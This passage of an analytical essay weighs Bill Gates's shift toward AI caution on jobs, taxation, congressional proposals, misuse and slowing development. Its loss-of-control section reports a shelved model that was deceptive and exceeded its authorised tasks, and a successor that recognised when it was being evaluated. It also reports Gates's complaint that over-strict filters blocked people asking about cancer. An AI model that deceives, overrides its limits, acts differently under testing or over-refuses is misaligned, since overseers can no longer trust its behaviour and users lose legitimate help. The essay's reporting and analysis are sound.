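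Reserving jobs for humans is easiest to defend where people value human contact. It is harder to defend in construction, because home buyers would pay more to protect builders' jobs, and a government would have to decide whose jobs to protect. Gates's answer is to let the list of reserved jobs change over time, but that would also give workers in every threatened occupation a reason to lobby for a place on it.

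His second proposal is a tax on robots and on AI tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process and that developers commonly charge by. American employers pay payroll tax on a worker's wages. If they buy a robot instead, they can usually deduct its whole cost at once, so the tax system encourages them to replace people. Gates thinks a tax on machines would slow that replacement a little and help pay for retraining and a stronger safety net. According to Axios, he has floated the idea for nearly a decade.

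The usual objection is that such a tax is inefficient because it leads some firms to keep a more expensive way of working, so the economy produces less than it could. A government could instead let firms automate, tax their profits and give the money to the workers who lost out. Gates accepts that his tax is not "optimally efficient" but replies that critics leave out the value of work to individuals and society. A cheque would replace a worker's wages but not the dignity and social contact that Gates thinks a job provides. He adds that AI will speed up innovation so much that society can accept a little inefficiency to keep people employed.

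That reply is reasonable for a small tax, provided AI brings the growth he expects. But he also wants the tax not to slow beneficial uses, such as making medicine and education cheaper, which would be difficult in practice. Officials could not tell from a token count whether a hospital used AI to diagnose patients or to replace its receptionists. They would have to look at what each buyer does with AI, and firms would have a reason to describe their use as beneficial.

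### Seven steps for Congress

On 4 December Gates published an open letter to the members of the new Congress that meets in January 2027. Gates, in *My open letter to Congress about AI*, called the comparison with personal computers and the internet "totally misleading" and proposed seven steps for the first 100 days. Fried (2026), in *Bill Gates wants new Congress to make AI a top priority*, described it as a rare call from him for specific domestic laws. The steps, in his order, combine promotion of AI with restraint:

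1. **Use AI in Congress.** Staff would use it to summarise bills, analyse budgets and help constituents. Lawmakers would also learn what they were regulating.
2. **Improve public services.** Congress would pay for trials that replace old government software and make it easier to claim benefits, with human help still available. The News International's *Bill Gates sets out seven priorities for AI policy in US* (2026) gives a timetable of six to twelve months.
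3. **Put one executive body in charge of AI policy.**
4. **Prepare for job losses.** Gates wants better tracking of the labour market, large-scale retraining and tax rules that favour hiring people. Marsano (2026), in *Bill Gates hands Congress 7-step AI plan*, reports his view that only the federal government can act on the necessary scale, as it did in the Great Depression and during COVID-19.
5. **Regulate the most powerful models.**
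6. **Protect children.** Federal standards for AI companions would require age checks and ban designs meant to replace human relationships.
7. **Strengthen defences against cyberattacks and biological attacks.** Developers would get incentives to replace vulnerable code written by people with safer code written by AI, and an AI-based system would give early warning of attacks.

The fifth step would require developers to share their safety evaluations with the government before they release an advanced model, and to report serious incidents in a standard form. Times of Oman's *'The stakes could not be higher'* (2026) reports that Gates is particularly concerned with biological, cybersecurity and loss-of-control risks. A developer might test whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen, whether it can break into a protected network, and whether it evades human supervision. Sharing the results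 before release would let officials learn of a dangerous ability while the company could still withhold the model.

Gates also wants regulators to be able to enforce restrictions, because a duty to share test results does not by itself let a government stop a release, and a company could design easy tests. He told Klein that relying on the industry to regulate itself was "just insane", and he rejected the view that companies' fear of lawsuits would keep AI safe. He said that makers of drugs, aircraft and cars also face lawsuits, but their products still have to meet safety rules.

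The second rule would ban the release of sufficiently powerful models in forms that let people remove the safeguards. It would mainly affect open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Users can retrain such a model to answer requests it once refused, or run it without monitoring, and the developer cannot recall the copies. When a company instead runs a model on its own computers, it can refuse dangerous requests, keep records and close a user's account.

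Gates told Klein that open models could remain free and customisable as long as they ran on platforms where governments could check that the safeguards were still in place. Users would no longer be able to run such a model privately on their own machines, which is much of the reason people choose open models. If Congress set the threshold too low, the law would restrict harmless research, and if it set the threshold too high, dangerous models would be in circulation before the law applied. American law also has limited reach over models that foreign developers publish.

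The success of these rules would depend heavily on the executive body in his third step. Responsibility for AI is now spread across several departments and agencies, which Gates argues makes it hard to hold anyone accountable. In August he warned leaders against dividing the problem into "multiple bureaucratic fiefdoms". The new body would have a clear mandate and the authority to direct policy across agencies. It would also recruit experts into government and set independent safety benchmarks, so that officials would not have to accept a company's own choice of tests. Gates thinks the lack of expertise is serious. He said in September that governments built up their own knowledge of nuclear weapons, whereas AI came out of private companies. Because the body would be part of the executive branch, how actively it worked would probably depend a good deal on the president of the day.

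### China and the AI companies

National rules would not protect a country from a virus made elsewhere. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bill Gates calls for creation of global body*, Gates wrote in August that countries with their own AI authorities would "still be exposed to risks that cross borders". He proposed an international organisation modelled partly on nuclear inspections and international aviation regulation. He said the countries that host the leading developers, or control critical parts of the supply chain, should start meeting before competition made cooperation harder. In the letter to Congress, he asked the United States to work with China against cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and wanted progress by the G7 summit that President Trump hosts in 2027. This request is narrower than one for a global slowdown and easier to agree on, because neither government gains if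 terrorists release a pathogen.

Gates also endorsed proposals for restrictions and safety standards from Amodei and, in a separate essay, from Altman and Brockman of OpenAI. In August he had written that AI companies should not be expected to lead on solutions, since some of the issues were outside their expertise and it was not their role in a democracy to decide them. These positions are consistent if the companies offer ideas and elected lawmakers choose among them. Gates says he had always wanted technology to advance "as fast as possible", but that his "feelings are different" with AI (Stan, 2026, *Bill Gates wants Congress to vet AI models and favour hiring people*).

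### The benefits he still expects

Gates still expects many of the benefits he predicted in 2023, including faster development of medicines and teaching suited to each pupil. He also thinks AI will help small American hospitals diagnose emergency patients when no specialist is on site. It could help family doctors keep in touch with patients between visits, help patients with test results and complicated medication schedules, and take over some of teachers' work.

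Gates expects AI's fastest effect in low-income countries to be in agriculture. Many farmers there have no reliable weather forecasts and nobody to advise them on seeds, soil or animal disease. He predicts that AI will soon give them better advice than the richest farmers get today.

He also objects to safeguards that obstruct such uses. In the interview where he called AI the most dangerous thing humans had ever gone near, he complained that Anthropic had made the filters on two of its models, Mythos and Fable, too strict. He said people who asked about cancer ended up with a smaller model.

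## Where the two views part, and what the evidence shows

Gates has changed his position on the speed of progress, jobs, misuse, loss of control and whether to slow AI development. Bragg summed up his older view as that AI would disrupt society about as much as the PC or the internet had, and that society would adapt. Enough has happened since 2023 to check some of his predictions, and the evidence does not always favour the newer ones.

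### Speed of progress

In March 2023, Gates expected developers to fix most of the models' errors in less than two years, and he thought strong AI could take a decade or a century. In his December letter to Congress, he wrote that AI would soon be substantially better than people at most tasks, with "no limit to how much better it can become". His view changed partly because he used the tools. In *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), he lists three times technology stunned him: when he saw the graphical interface in 1980, when GPT-4 was demonstrated at his house, and when he looked closely at Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, this year. Programming is the subject he knows best, and he found the tool "in a meaningful sense better than I am".

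His prediction about errors has failed, since the two years ended in early 2025. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, asks models factual questions and measures how often a model that lacks the right answer gives a wrong one instead of declining to answer. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. A month earlier, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* put the rate at 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and at 11% and 4% for two Google models. These rates cover only the questions a model failed, so a model with a high rate can still be right most of the time. Gates had also disagreed with researchers who thought invented facts were an inherent problem of language models, and the 4% rate supports his view. It shows that developers can make a model guess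 much less, although a model can also get a low rate by declining more questions, with no gain in accuracy.

Gates was too cautious about how soon AI would make scientific discoveries. In early 2023 he told Konrad that scientific invention by AI might be five or ten years away. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported that Alpöge found the proof with the company's model, Claude. A computer has checked every step of the proof.

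Forecasts of AGI still differ by decades. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gives a 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" arriving before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). The Forecasting Research Institute (June 2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, asked a panel about a harder milestone: AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it comes this century, the median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with a strong forecasting record, said 2047. The panel answered in April and May, before the autumn's results in mathematics. Benjamin Todd (October 2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public were furthest off, while company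 leaders were slightly too optimistic. This is weak evidence that the milestone will come before 2047, because people can underestimate next year's test scores and still be right about the last difficult steps.

The best objection to Gates's present view is that the most impressive progress has come where answers are easy to check. A computer can verify a proof or run a program, so developers can have a model make many attempts and reward the ones that work. A manager's decision or a lawyer's advice cannot be checked as quickly. Progress in mathematics and programming therefore does not show that AI will soon be better at most tasks. Trials in ordinary occupations would show this if experienced people judged the results months later.

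### Jobs

In 2023, Gates predicted that AI would change work about as much as the PC had. He now expects permanent job losses and calls the new era "utterly, absolutely, completely, totally different" from earlier ones. He told The New York Times that AI would spread across the whole economy, leaving little room for one industry to hire workers who had lost their jobs in another.

The American labour market does not look like that yet. *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (HRD America, December 2026) gave an unemployment rate of 4.0%, though hiring had stalled. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026 (*Goldman crunches the layoff math*, Fortune, December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while American employers normally lay off more than a million people a month. Goldman also estimated that construction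 work tied to data centres was 319,000 jobs above its trend. Those jobs outnumber the layoffs, which fits Gates's remark in September that AI had so far created more work than it had destroyed. But the construction jobs are temporary, and few paralegals will take them.

Layoff counts also miss people who were never hired. In a November 2026 report, covered by Axios in *1m+ missing jobs*, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend predicts. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The two organisations attribute the gap to missing hires and name AI as a possible cause.

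AI is a possible cause of the decline, but a comparison with an earlier trend also captures every other change since that trend ended. Companies hired heavily in 2021 and 2022, and then interest rates rose. The decline also began a month after GPT-4's release, when few employers could have reorganised their work around it. In *High tech leader demands restraints on AI*, Gates relies on a narrower finding, that employment fell among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. This is better evidence because it concerns the jobs where AI should have an effect. But an ordinary slump in hiring could also explain it, since slumps hit young workers first too. Companies' own explanations are no more reliable. An executive may prefer to blame AI for cuts that falling sales would have forced anyway, or may keep quiet about AI to avoid a quarrel with staff.

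So AI has probably removed some entry-level office jobs, but nobody has shown how many. Gates told Congress that the effect was still relatively small, according to Marsano, and in August he wrote that AI was hitting white-collar jobs "modestly". His comparison with the PC has fit the first three and a half years fairly well.

Critics can therefore say that he is asking for new taxes based on a forecast. A year before Gates's essay, David Sacks called fears of job losses overhyped. Sacks, a venture capitalist, was the White House's chief AI adviser until the spring of 2026 and has advised it from outside since then. Fortune (2025) reported his view that people stand to gain most by learning to use AI for new opportunities. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, accepts a tax on robots that replace workers but not one on tokens. In *Bill Gates diagnoses problems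 with AI, but an expert questions his prescription*, he told Hutchinson (2026) that taxing tokens is "like taxing keystrokes on a typewriter", because it "measures effort, not displacement of workers".

Gates has made one prediction that could settle the disagreement, which is that jobs lost to AI will not come back when the economy recovers. He will have been right if interest rates fall and businesses expand, but white-collar hiring revives only in the occupations less exposed to AI. The job-market tracking he wants from Congress would make it much easier to compare hiring across occupations.

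### Misuse

In 2023 Gates thought AI would help defenders as well as attackers, and he mentioned biological weapons only in passing. He now says AI has crossed dangerous thresholds in both biology and cyberattacks. He told GeekWire that the industry's old warning signs also included emotional dependence on machines, mass job losses and loss of control, and that "we're in the process of crossing every single one of those thresholds."

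The most direct test in biology is a randomized trial by Hong and colleagues (February 2026). *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* studied 153 novices in a real laboratory and found that help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. The result matters because hands-on skill is one of the main obstacles to making a pathogen, and a chatbot cannot do the physical work. But a trial of that size can miss a moderate effect. The models also dated from mid-2025, whereas Gates says that AI crossed the threshold in early 2026, and he worries more about determined small groups than about beginners.

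Anthropic's assessments are more recent. It sets a lower threshold for help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons and a higher one for help with novel weapons. *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November, Anthropic judged that a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. Anthropic is judging its own product, and would presumably lose out if a model crossed the higher threshold. Even so, its judgements support only part of what Gates said. A new pathogen worse than smallpox would be a novel weapon, and on Anthropic's assessment the models have not reached that threshold.

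Sacks attacked the number of deaths Gates gave. *Silicon Valley Investor David Sacks Torched Bill Gates Over His Claim* (Terzo, 2026) describes a clip Sacks reposted on 1 October, which attributes to him the line "There are no facts or evidence to justify these types of numbers." Sacks is right that Gates offered no calculation. But the figure was a worst case for a catastrophe that hasn't happened, so no record of one could support it. The useful evidence would come from a larger version of the laboratory trial, with current models and some participants already trained in biology.

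Gates has a stronger case on cyberattacks. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026) reports that each company, while testing unreleased models, separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies informed the US government first, named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers. But both companies brought forward their own move to those standards to the first half of 2027. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (The Record, December 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency considers the discovery new and valid.

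If a model can find flaws in cryptography now in use, Gates is right that AI has become dangerous in the wrong hands. But in this case the companies that found the flaws reported them, which is what he hoped in 2023 would happen. The result could be different once less careful developers, or thieves, have equally capable models. His forecast of a significant cyberattack in the news every week will not settle the question, because such attacks were common before AI and he did not say that AI had to be involved. Better evidence would be how many attacks investigators trace to AI, and whether defenders are repairing flaws faster or more slowly than attackers exploit them.

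### Loss of control

Gates wrote in 2023 that loss of control was no more urgent than it had been a few months before, because AI could not set its own goals. GeekWire reports that he used to expect the problem "many years from now" and is no longer convinced. He referred to a podcast interview in which Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety research group Redwood Research, said that developers understand less of what happens inside AI systems as the systems become more capable, and that sufficiently advanced models could end up working against their makers.

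Tests of current models give some support to this expert's opinion. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Its system card, which Mowshowitz quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), recorded more signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use, so good results are less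 reassuring.

These findings support what Gates wrote in August, that AI systems occasionally act in ways their designers did not intend. They do not show a model with lasting goals against human interests, like the hostile machine Gates asked about in 2023. A model that exceeds its authority may only be pursuing its assigned task with too little regard for the limits. That would still be dangerous if the model had access to a bank or a power grid.

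In the August 2025 statement that called job fears overhyped, Sacks also said that "The Doomer narratives were wrong", since no uncontrollable superintelligence had appeared. But those who fear superintelligence expect the danger from systems much more capable than those of 2025. A better objection is that OpenAI found the shelved model's fault in testing and kept the model back, as a carmaker would with faulty brakes. This works as long as testing keeps finding the faults, which is less certain when a model can tell that it is being tested. Tests by outsiders, in conditions a model cannot distinguish from real work, would help to settle whether such faults become rarer or more common as models improve. If they become more common, Gates's move away from "many years" will look justified.

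### Slowing down

In 2023 Gates argued that pausing only the "good guys" would be self-defeating. In August 2026 he wrote that he would probably support a credible plan for slowing AI globally. He still holds his main objection to a pause, although the two remarks, which Hutchinson set side by side, look like a reversal. He still doubts that everyone would take part, and he now blames "geopolitical and economic incentives". But he has changed his mind about whether a slowdown is desirable. In 2023 he did not understand why laboratories should stop, and now he says the world needs time.

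Gates told GeekWire that most of the people he talks to say they might slow AI development if everyone else did. Gizmodo's *Bill Gates Warns Humanity About AI* lists Altman, Amodei and DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis among the supporters of a global committee to monitor and pace AI development. It adds that competition between companies, and between America and China, has mostly drowned out such proposals.

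Sacks says that companies asking governments to slow everyone down don't need Washington's permission to slow down themselves, as Bolt (2026) reports in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*. OpenAI proved this when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but it had a replacement on the market in November, only a month after Astra's planned release. Retraining workers and building new institutions would take years, and a company that waited that long alone would expect to lose its customers to rivals.

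The Trump administration prefers voluntary measures. An executive order of June 2026 asks companies to let the government test their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release, and bars officials from making the programme a licensing requirement. Gates asked GeekWire what threshold the testers were looking for and what would happen when a model crossed it. "The whole thing seems so empty to me," he said. In late September Google and other leading developers signed a further voluntary agreement with the White House. It provides for independent auditors, which is an improvement, but companies can withdraw from it.

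Many in Silicon Valley and the administration see warnings like Gates's as part of the problem. On the day of the August essay, CTV News predicted resistance from people who blame "doomer" attitudes for AI's bad reputation. Bove (2026) reported in January that Sacks equated calls for more safety infrastructure with giving up the race for AI dominance. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks said of the fear of AI, "I think this is becoming a panic." Gates rejects trust in liability law, but according to Constantin, Ezra Klein called it the governing view in Washington and attributed it to Trump, Sacks and, to a degree, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

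Calling someone a doomer does not answer his argument, but the critics also raise a practical problem. In another clip that Sacks reposted, a critic asks how Gates would stop Chinese models "from developing these capabilities". Etzioni, who thinks Gates has "the diagnosis right", raised the same problem more mildly. He said that a tax on American tokens could send customers to Chinese models, and that existing agencies could act sooner than new ones. Gates can reply that China fears terrorists too, but that fear gives China little reason to slow its own research.

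Others think Gates asks for too little. Weingarten, the teachers' union leader, wants an immediate pause in the development and deployment of advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks, Fried reported. In the same week Senator Bernie Sanders urged the country to treat AI as a national emergency. Gates's own description of the danger supports their case. If AI is the most dangerous thing humans have ever gone near, it seems odd to let companies build the next model and test it afterwards. Someone could steal a dangerous model before its release, or the model could misbehave while its developers were using it internally. Gates has to answer that a pause is not achievable. That is doubtful for American companies, since Congress could order one, but he is probably right about the rest of the world, and a pause in America alone would have the defect he pointed out in 2023.

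Any plan is therefore credible only if governments can verify compliance. They would need a way to detect a large training run in another country, and enough trust to let inspectors in. Gates's narrower proposal, an agreement with China on cyberattacks and bioterrorism by the 2027 G7 summit, would be an early test of that trust. If the two governments cannot cooperate against terrorists, whom both fear, they are unlikely to open their data centres to each other's inspectors.
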